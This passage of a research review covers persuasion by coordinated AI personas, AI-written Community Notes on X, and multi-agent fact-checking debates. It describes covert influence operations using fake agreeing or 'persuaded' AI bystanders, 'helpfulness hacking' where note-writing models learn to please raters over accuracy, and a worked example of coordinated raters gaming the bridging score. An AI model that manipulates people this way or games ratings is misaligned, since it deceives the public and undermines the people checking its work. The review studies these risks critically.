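|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People were therefore much more likely to stick to a correct answer when a single adviser dissented. The difference may be partly due to the cases, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose when the advisers would agree. Cases on which all the advisers agreed may have contained clues that also swayed the participants.

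Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, since it also led people to correct many of their own mistakes. The advisers made somewhat different errors, so their agreement was some evidence that they were right, unlike agreement among personas run by one operator.

Tsuchiya and Baba also looked at why people switched. Some participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be right, and others wrote that they felt they had to go along with it. The statistical evidence for either motive is weak. Three of the 18 correlations between switching and people's ratings of the advisers' pressure or intelligence were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

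In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared factual claims with questions of value. Their 127 participants chatted with three agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In a third, the two supportive agents switched sides one after the other.

On factual claims, opinions changed most when all three agents opposed the participant from the start, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than when the opposition grew gradually. Differences on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. But these figures count any change, including movement away from the agents' position. The corresponding difference in the direction of change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), so the study provides better evidence that unanimous opposition changes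 people's opinions than that it moves them towards the agents' position.

### An agent that plays the audience

Agents can also create apparent agreement by being persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had a persuader agent urge 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For three-quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation and at first doubted the advice. When Yuu accepted the advice in the third turn, participants became more accepting at that moment, and their attitudes changed more overall than when they talked to the persuader alone. The effect was largest when Yuu had chatted with participants beforehand. When Yuu remained unconvinced, attitudes changed less.

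An influence operation could use this, because a fake bystander who says they were persuaded may attract less suspicion than another fake advocate. Sasaki and Inaba cite earlier work by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding more persuaders made people feel alienated and less willing to agree. However, healthy eating is an easy test, since few people oppose it in principle.

### If people know that the agents share an operator

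None of these studies compared participants who were told that one operator controlled all the agents with participants who saw the same messages but were not told. The closest evidence comes from people who knew or suspected they were dealing with AI.

Song and colleagues think their participants saw the agents as one system repeating itself, which would explain why agreement added pressure but not credibility. If so, revealing that the agents share an operator would remove agreement's value as evidence but not all of the wish to fit in. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also knew their advisers were AI, but unanimity still influenced them strongly. People can know that several agents are AI without knowing whether they have one source, and these participants may have assumed, correctly, that different systems had reached the same answer separately.

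Suspicion can also make an operator's attempt at persuasion backfire. Some of Lee and Lee's participants decided that repetitive or unresponsive agents were putting coordinated pressure on them, and held more firmly to their original opinion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* found that people in mixed groups at first avoided wording from partners they took for AI, but gradually adopted it as it became the group's norm. Recognising an AI may therefore protect people less once its position seems to be the majority's.

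Labelling each account as AI would not show how many separate sources there are, which is the most important fact. Lee and Lee suggest showing users when agents share tools, memory or sources. Song and colleagues want platforms to limit the number of bots each organisation can run. Both measures depend on knowing who controls the accounts, which covert operators try to hide.

### Votes and long-held beliefs

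The studies that used several agents measured opinions during a session or right after it, so they cannot show how long the changes lasted. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Longer-lasting change is possible, since *Can AI Change Your View?* cites work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand that found that conversations with a single AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. None of the studies described here tested whether a group of agents would have a more durable effect than one.

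Voting is even further removed from what the experiment measured. Song and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral topics, and people may be much harder to persuade about a party they have supported for decades. Friends and family can also reinforce a long-held belief after the session ends. Paid participants have to read what the agents write, whereas voters can scroll past it.

Laboratory experiments could also underestimate the effect, because a covert persona can befriend someone over months, and a target who doesn't know it is a machine has no reason to discount what it says on that account. Researchers could measure the effect on votes by exposing randomly chosen voters to such personas, but doing so without consent would repeat the Zurich experiment's central mistake and could affect a real election.

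## Community Notes: AI writers and human raters

Unlike the accounts in the Zurich experiment, which hid that they were AI, the AI writers on X (formerly Twitter) work openly. They draft Community Notes, short corrections with sources that can appear under misleading posts. People rate the drafts, and the ratings determine which notes the public sees. By June 2026, an AI writer run by X was producing about half of the notes that appeared, so this is probably the largest case of AI and people sharing a monitoring task.

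X started the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. In November 2022, X renamed it Community Notes and began showing notes directly beneath posts, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

### How a note reaches the public

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own system.

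1. Users ask for a note with a request button, or reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?"
2. X sorts these posts into four feeds according to how strong the demand is. In June 2026 the smallest feed received about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400.
3. An AI writer takes a post from a feed, researches it and proposes a note of up to 280 characters with a link to a source. A human contributor can write about any post without waiting for a request.
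4. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A label tells them if AI wrote it.
5. A program combines the ratings. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to qualify as helpful and five to be rejected. Until then it remains undecided.
6. A helpful note appears under the post for everyone.

New AI writers must first submit 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, the number of notes they can submit depends on their results:

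hit rate = (helpful notes − rejected notes) ÷ all notes

A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its rejected ones, divided by a total that leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If a writer's last 100 notes include 15 helpful ones and 5 rejected ones, its hit rate is 10 per cent and it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent the limit is 500 a day. Because the limit depends on the hit rate, a careless AI writer can't simply flood the system.

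### The bridging formula

Community Notes uses bridging, which ranks notes by whether people who usually disagree both rate them helpful. Under a majority vote, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. The program estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice this estimate closely matches the political left-right divide.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for the rating that a particular person is expected to give a particular note:

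predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The product of the two viewpoints accounts for support that a note gets because it suits one side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. X's usual threshold for showing a note has long been 0.40.

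Suppose 12 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 4 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The general mean is 0.30, and all the raters are equally generous.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Average rating | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Not shown |
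| B | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Shown |

For Note A, the predicted rating has to be 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

0.30 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1
0.30 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0

Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.20. For Note B, both sides average 0.75, so *i*ₙ = 0.45. In effect, the score estimates how someone halfway between the two sides would rate the note. Note A gains nothing from having three left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one.

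A note can also score 0.45 with unequal support from the two sides, for example if everyone on the left and half of those on the right found it helpful. R Street describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls a note's score towards zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings.

### The growth of AI writing

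X announced AI writers in July 2025 with the assurance "Humans still in charge", according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. X accepted the first AI writer on 2 September. By 18 November, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor since the start of September, according to Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. The share has since risen sharply.

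| Period | AI writers counted | Share of notes written | Share of notes shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 8 accounts | Not given | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | X's Community Writer only | 41% | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

The first row averages over seven months of fast growth, so it understates AI accounts' share of notes by the spring. That share was still only 12.7 per cent in March, but a single AI system wrote 41 per cent of notes in June.

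Indicator's claim in May that the power to correct posts was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" was probably only partly right, because some of the eight accounts may have been X's own. The Community Writer belongs to X, runs from several accounts, and was producing more than half of the visible notes a month later. Miller and colleagues emphasise that users, rather than the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Users still control the ratings, but X now writes most of the notes that pass. The Community Writer's code is public, so outsiders can at least inspect its prompts and filters.

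### From 683,000 posts to 946 notes

The Community Writer gets its posts through the same feeds as any other AI writer. The table shows what happened to posts in the largest feed over four weeks in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note on the post could succeed | 116,649 |
| The writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| A draft passes the checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
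| Raters find a note helpful | 946 |

Two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, research and draft the notes. One was also trained on which notes raters liked. Other models then predict whether raters would find the draft helpful, compare it with recent notes that failed, and check it against screenshots of the pages it cites. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

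The filters also discard posts that deserve a note. The largest feed contained 73 per cent of the posts on which a person wrote a helpful note, but only 56 per cent were left after the first filter. Human writers are therefore still needed. Of the posts that had a visible note in June, 30 per cent had no AI draft.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

In R Street's data, 18.0 per cent of AI notes were shown, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. But the two groups were doing rather different jobs. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned and lose quota when their notes fail, while people write notes on any post, including a great deal of cryptocurrency spam. About 18 per cent of human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading, which no AI note did. R Street says that AI writers had no way to submit such notes, but X's developer documentation lists the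 option.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time people did better, and 18.0 per cent of human notes were shown, compared with 13.1 per cent of AI notes. But the AI had to wait for users to flag a post. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

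To remove this advantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This difference is statistically significant but small, and the number of notes that passed the threshold did not differ significantly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71 per cent of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 54 per cent of the remaining comparisons.

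In Li and Bakker's study, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. The study's main model implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes. Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum therefore seems generous, and AI writers may be less good at bridging political divides than the average rating suggests.

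The clearest weakness of AI writers is that they make unnecessary corrections. Among raters in this study who criticised a note, 37 per cent called an AI note unnecessary, compared with 26 per cent for human notes. R Street cites an AI note that pointed out that a public figure was in Germany for a security conference, when the post was about the discussion there. In *World's First AI Community Note*, an early operator, nathanpmyoung, reported that his notes had been seen over 700,000 times in three weeks. His first version also produced "far too many mediocre/bad notes", in words R Street quotes, and he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

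### Too many drafts for the raters

Before X admitted any AI writers, Li and colleagues warned that too many drafts could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X, so the company knew about the risk. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings and so had almost no chance of being shown.

Miller and colleagues reply that their AI writer saves effort, because it used 22 per cent of all ratings to produce 52 per cent of the visible notes. This is a strong point in its favour, but the comparison overstates the AI's advantage a little, because notes on widely seen posts keep collecting ratings and human notes often start collecting them earlier. The same caution applies to R Street's estimate that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

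R Street also predicted that about 6,200 of the 7,040 AI notes it found with too few ratings would be shown if enough people rated them, because 89 per cent of the AI notes that reached a verdict were found helpful. This estimate is almost certainly too high. Raters can ignore a note that seems pointless, so the notes they skip are probably worse than the notes they rate.

R Street proposes, among other remedies, adding AI raters whose ratings would count for less than a person's. This would increase capacity but weaken the main safeguard, especially if AI raters tended to miss the same mistakes as AI writers (correlated error). Li and colleagues wanted only people to rate notes because they think trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes rather than who writes them.

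Sharing the drafting between people and AI has not solved the problem either. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by 5 May. The final versions scored better than the first drafts, so the suggestions seem to have helped. Grok accepted 38 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1 per cent of those that made a value judgement.

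Yet only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were found helpful, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes. De and colleagues think a shortage of ratings is a key reason. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Because X treats each revision as a new note, it relies on its busiest volunteers to rate the same note again, but only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version rated the second.

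De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from the earlier ratings over to the new version. This makes sense when Grok has only tidied the wording, but it would be riskier if the revision changed the note's main claim, because the earlier raters never saw the new claim. Collaborative notes may also have covered harder posts, since 77 per cent of those posts had no other note.

### Writing to please the raters

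Raters can find a note helpful even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to earn good ratings learns to sound neutral and well sourced whether or not it is right. They still proposed training models on ratings, and the Community Writer now does this. Raters' past judgements shape its choice of posts, one of its drafting models and most of its filters.

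None of the comparisons between AI and human notes described above used independent experts to check whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker's data include raters' reasons for criticising notes, which hint at how accurate the notes were.

| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

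Raters found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced, and both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy ratings is not. These results are consistent with the AI being better at presentation than at getting the facts right, but they don't establish that, because raters may be poor judges of accuracy. A polished note might also discourage them from opening the links.

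There are some protections. Anyone in the programme can write a rival note, and the Community Writer rejects drafts on posts with images or video if the cited page doesn't support the claim. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But that study was published in 2024, before AI writers were introduced, and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it while a person judges. It would be simpler to have professional fact-checkers examine a random sample of AI notes, including some that raters liked.

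### Similar drafts and fewer human writers

Li and colleagues also feared that AI notes would converge on a bland style because it is the safest way to avoid offending either side. Nobody seems to have measured whether notes have become more alike. The conditions for convergence exist, since one system now writes two-fifths of all notes and both of its drafting models are versions of Grok. Li and Bakker's independent writer also used Grok for its research, so accounts with different owners can miss the same information.

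People could fill those gaps if they keep writing. Indicator found that the number of monthly active authors fell by 8.4 per cent in 2025, but AI writers were active for only the last few months of that year. R Street found that people's output held fairly steady through March 2026, at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, and saw no sign that AI was displacing human writers.

Later figures are less reassuring. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and report that the daily number of visible notes rose 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52 per cent in September, the output of everyone else would be:

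1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89

That is 11 per cent fewer visible notes than before AI writers arrived, and other AI writers wrote some of them. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover different months, but it suggests that AI notes have replaced some human notes as well as adding to them.

Replacement isn't necessarily a loss, because a volunteer who sees a good AI note can spend the time on something else. Miller and colleagues interpret posts with only AI notes as cases where people saw the note and were satisfied, but perhaps no one would have written a note for many of those posts anyway. The more serious risk is that people lose interest in the whole programme, including rating, which AI writers depend on.

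### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it hard for one side to win by numbers, but it gives a lot of influence to raters whose side is scarce. In the earlier example, Note A failed because none of the four right-leaning raters found it helpful. Suppose three accounts with right-leaning records join in and rate it helpful. Three of the seven right-leaning ratings, or 0.43, are now favourable, and the score is halfway between the two sides' averages, minus the general mean:

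(1 + 0.43) ÷ 2 − 0.30 = 0.41

Note A now passes the threshold. Blocking Note B is even easier, because one more "not helpful" rating from a rater on the right would lower its score from 0.45 to 0.375. Real notes often have many more ratings, and the real system has further checks, so an attacker would usually need more accounts.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested such attacks on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. In the worst cases, the algorithm published almost no truly helpful notes. Coordinated raters could also completely suppress the notes they targeted while leaving others largely unaffected, so an attack might not show up in overall statistics. The simulations do not establish that anyone has done this on X.

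X has some defences. Community Notes documentation from 2024 describes giving more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different views find helpful, but a patient attacker could build a good record by rating obvious cases honestly. The rule that only people may rate is also difficult to enforce, because a rating is a choice and perhaps a few tags, which an agent can produce. Li and colleagues recommend checking that each rater is a distinct person without revealing their identity, limiting the influence of any one account, and looking for accounts that act together, which has the same difficulties as detecting covert networks elsewhere.

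The Community Writer deletes some of its own notes, which may also make it easier to manipulate. It can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, whereas X's scoring program generally needs at least five ratings to reject one. The model accounts for raters' viewpoints, so three hostile ratings from one side may not be enough. Still, a few early raters probably have more influence over an AI note than over a note that its human author leaves up.

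### Notes that arrive late

Miller and colleagues cite research in which attaching a note to a post reduced its reposts by 46 per cent. People who saw the post before the note appeared and never came back to it won't see the note, so its value depends heavily on timing.

AI can write a note in minutes, but this removes only part of the delay. In June 2026 the typical post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed, and about ten hours old when it entered the smallest. Rating then adds more time. In R Street's data, the median time from writing to first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, and one note in ten took nearly two days.

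The Community Writer is fairly quick by these standards. When it and another writer both wrote notes on a post, its note came first 60 per cent of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Its notes made up 52 per cent of those shown and received 55 per cent of the views, so its speed may have helped a little.

X could save more time by lowering the number of ratings a note needs, but this would make mistakes more likely and manipulation easier. It could also let AI writers see posts before users have questioned them, but they would have far more posts to search and less evidence of which ones needed a note. Even in the largest feed, where at least one user had shown some doubt about each post, the Community Writer produced about one helpful note for every 720 posts.

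## Teams of AI agents that check facts

In Community Notes, people decide which AI drafts the public sees. Other fact-checking systems leave more of the judging to several AI agents, which study the evidence, argue about it or vote. A person may see only the verdict. The agents sometimes catch one another's mistakes, as designers hope, but much of the benefit seems to come from using more computing power, and agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

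### One claim through a debate

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, describe DebateCV, a system in which two agents argue about a claim and a third decides who is right. They modelled it on sessions at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, where fact-checkers challenge each other's assessments. One of their test claims was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. DebateCV handled it as follows:

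1. Both debaters received the same documents about the claim.
2. The Affirmative Debater cited several sources saying that she was confirmed that day by 52 votes to 48.
3. The Negative Debater replied that "confirmed" could mean the date she took up her duties, 27 October.
4. The Moderator summarised the arguments. It can order another round, and it ends the debate when the arguments stop changing.
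5. The Moderator ruled that the claim was about the confirmation and not the swearing-in, so the evidence supported it.

A single agent with access to the evidence had noticed both dates and wrongly called the evidence conflicting. But three agents that voted without debating also got this claim right.

Debate made more difference to a claim that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The single agent and the three voters all accepted the claim because an amendment to require this care had failed. The Negative Debater pointed out that the law already required it and that the amendment had failed because it was redundant. He and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they do not show how often debate helps.

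DebateCV covers only the middle of a fact-checker's job. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a pipeline of four agents that starts earlier. The first agent splits a claim into parts and discards any that cannot be verified. The others write search queries, gather evidence and reach a verdict. The first agent might split the Barrett claim into two parts, that she was confirmed and the date it happened. If the claim had added that her confirmation was a disgrace, the agent would drop that part.

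In *Tool-MAD* (2026), the debaters write new search queries in every round to look for an answer to their opponent's last point. The debate ends as soon as they agree, and a judge decides only if they still disagree after the last round. DebateCV has no human review, so a newsroom that used it would have to add that step.

### What the debate added

He and colleagues tested DebateCV on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. The table shows how often each system gave the right verdict, first with the evidence the fact-checkers had used and then with evidence from an automatic search.

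| System | Model giving the verdict | Fact-checkers' evidence | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Vote of three agents | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two cooperating agents | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| Single agent, trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, trained Moderator | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 72.0% |

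With GPT-4o, debate clearly beat the single agent, but it beat two cooperating agents by only three claims with the fact-checkers' evidence and two with the automatic search. Having agents take opposite sides therefore seems to add very little.

Training mattered much more. A small Llama model trained to verify claims scored 70.2 per cent on its own with the automatic search, well above the GPT-4o debate. Adding a debate raised this by 1.8 points, or nine claims. That gain may partly come from using a second model, because the trained Moderator seems to have received arguments written by GPT-4o-mini, while the single Llama agent worked alone.

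Debate cost about 2.1 cents per claim, compared with 0.6 cents for the single agent. He and colleagues did not test a single agent with debate's larger budget. The closest comparison is the vote of three, which cost more (2.8 cents) and did worse. However, debate used about a third more tokens than the vote, and was probably cheaper only because it used GPT-4o-mini for most of the arguing.

### Giving one agent the same budget

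A team has less of any fixed budget left for thinking, because every agent needs instructions and has to read the others' messages. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each call to a model:

tokens per call = (total budget − instructions and message history) ÷ (agents × rounds)

Suppose a team of three agents has 12,000 tokens for two rounds, and each agent uses 1,000 of them on instructions and old messages. That leaves 9,000 tokens for reasoning across six calls, or 1,500 per call. A single agent with the same overhead would have 11,000 tokens for one long attempt.

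*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews tests that gave each method the same budget. In one, debate did no better than self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In another, which used questions that required combining several facts, a single model call matched or beat five team designs. The teams became competitive only when the text they read was heavily corrupted.

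*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*. Information theory then guarantees that

information about *Y* in *C* ≥ information about *Y* in *M*

A summary cannot contain more evidence than the documents behind it, so an ideal reader would always prefer the documents. But a real model can overlook a crucial line in a long text, and a second agent might find it. The argument also doesn't apply if the agents search separately and find different documents, because their messages then contain evidence that a single agent never had.

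Some teams do outperform a single agent while using about the same number of tokens. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested agents that look for defects in artificial websites. Its coordinated checkers directed each new check to the parts that an earlier defect was most likely to affect. They raised the share of workable tasks from 70.4 to 87.4 per cent, with only slightly more tokens than a single checker. This is good evidence that well-targeted coordination can help, although the designers were testing their own method, and on website defects rather than factual claims.

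Larger improvements often come with much more computation. In *VeRA* (2026), debate raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 55.1 to 92.5 per cent, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge.

### Removing one role at a time

Researchers can estimate what a role contributes by removing it and running the system again.

| System | Role removed | Measure | Full team | Without the role |
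|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFact | Text search | Accuracy | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| AgentFact | Planning | Accuracy | 57.0% | 52.7% |
| AgentFact | Image search and analysis | Accuracy | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| AgentFact | Intermediate reasoning | Accuracy | 57.0% | 54.1% |
| MERMAID | Splitting the claim | Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| CLAIR-Fin | Debate | Faithfulness to evidence | 0.889 | 0.770 |

AgentFact, described in *RW-Post* (2025), checks posts with text and images. Removing text search reduced its performance several times as much as removing any other role. In *MERMAID* (2026), splitting claims raised macro-F1 by 0.03 on each of three test sets, one of which is in the table. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every type of verdict equal weight. *TRUST Agents* (2026), which adds a jury of AI personas, also lists search quality as one of two main bottlenecks, along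 with judging how certain to be. Its jury often declined to give a verdict. A search can also go wrong because someone has planted pages for agents to find.

The debate result calls for more caution. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which checks financial claims, sends a claim to debate only when the evidence for it looks weak, which happened with about 65 per cent of claims. When debate was removed, those claims got no second check. The resulting drop therefore shows that doubtful claims need a second check, but one careful agent might have done it just as well.

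An extra checker can also make a team worse. In *TeamBench* (2026), which covers a range of tasks other than fact-checking, removing the agent that verified the work raised the average score by 5.5 points. Verifiers in a related test approved 49.4 per cent of the work that an automatic grader had rejected.

### Five votes that count as one and a half

Voting is the simplest way to combine several checkers. Suppose five checkers each judge a claim true or false, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

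10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

The vote would be right 94.2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in 60 per cent of cases all five copy one answer. In those cases the vote is only as good as one checker:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.942 ≈ 0.857

Accuracy falls to 85.7 per cent, so most of the benefit of the four extra checkers disappears. Correlated errors have a similar effect even when the agents never see each other's answers.

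A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. In the example *r* is 0.6, so five votes are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent votes.

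Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models judged how one sentence related to another, a task close to judging whether evidence supports a claim. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. On the other two datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote.

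The correct answers in Kohli's test were the majority views of 100 people, and a third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Questions with checkable answers leave less room for interpretation, but models share errors there too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which model was right.

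Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and also found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. Replacing every agent with a better model may therefore improve each vote while making the votes more alike.

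Giving copies of one model different roles does little to fix this. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had copies of GPT-5.5 judge whether evidence supported a claim, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Ji rewrote the roles' instructions in several ways, but the copies got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version.

Ji's panel scored from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher than a single agent, depending on the dataset. But the single agent used GPT-5 mini, so even the improvements can't be credited to debate. A stronger reasoning model working alone beat the panel on the dataset where the panel's gain was largest.

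### When the wrong agent wins the argument

Agents that debate can correct each other's errors but can also spread them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall as a debate continued, even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. Agents often abandoned correct answers after reading others' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them.

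*SLMJury* (2026) tested debate among three copies of a small model. When the copies disagreed at the start, incorrect arguments swayed the correct copy in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 87.0 per cent, because the copies often agreed at once, which ended the debate. Mixing three different models did more harm. The best mixed team scored 84.5 per cent, over three points below its strongest member's score alone.

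A correct agent can also persuade the others. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that overturning a wrong consensus improved a team's accuracy more than any other change, but this was uncommon. Pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct themselves. Debate was most reliable when agents started in a correct majority. They then ended up right more than 97 per cent of the time, but a simple vote would also have given the right answer in those cases.

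*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer during the debate, but the final step did not select it.

These studies show that agents give in to their peers, but the role of confidence is less clear. Confidence would be a poor guide to accuracy. In Ji's panel, verdicts given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, while those with 60 to 70 per cent confidence were right 63 per cent of the time. The first agent to speak also tended to pull the panel towards its role's preference. On a set of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73 to 81 per cent depending on the order of speakers.

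An AI judge can fail to choose between two debaters when it should. Before training, DebateCV's Llama Moderator wrongly declared the evidence conflicting for 26.2 per cent of claims, compared with 12.6 per cent for a single agent. He et al. think it did this so as not to contradict either debater. Training reduced the figure to 1.5 per cent, so this weakness is fixable.

### A taxonomy of failures

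Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of AI agent teams at work to find out what goes wrong more generally. Expert annotators identified 14 types of failure in the records, and a language model then applied these labels to many more records. An earlier version of the dataset covered 150 tasks and five programs for running agent teams, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It grew to over 1,600 records from seven popular programs, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

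The taxonomy has three main categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares for each type of failure in its own agents' runs, which add up as follows:

| Category | Share of failures | How it could happen in a fact-checking team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent repeats a search that it has already done |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | One agent finds a correction but doesn't mention it |
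| Verification | 24% | The last agent approves a verdict without opening the source |

Repeated steps were the most common failure it lists, at 15.7 per cent. Such percentages depend on the systems and tasks, so the categories are more useful than the figures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used these categories to diagnose teams that estimated probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

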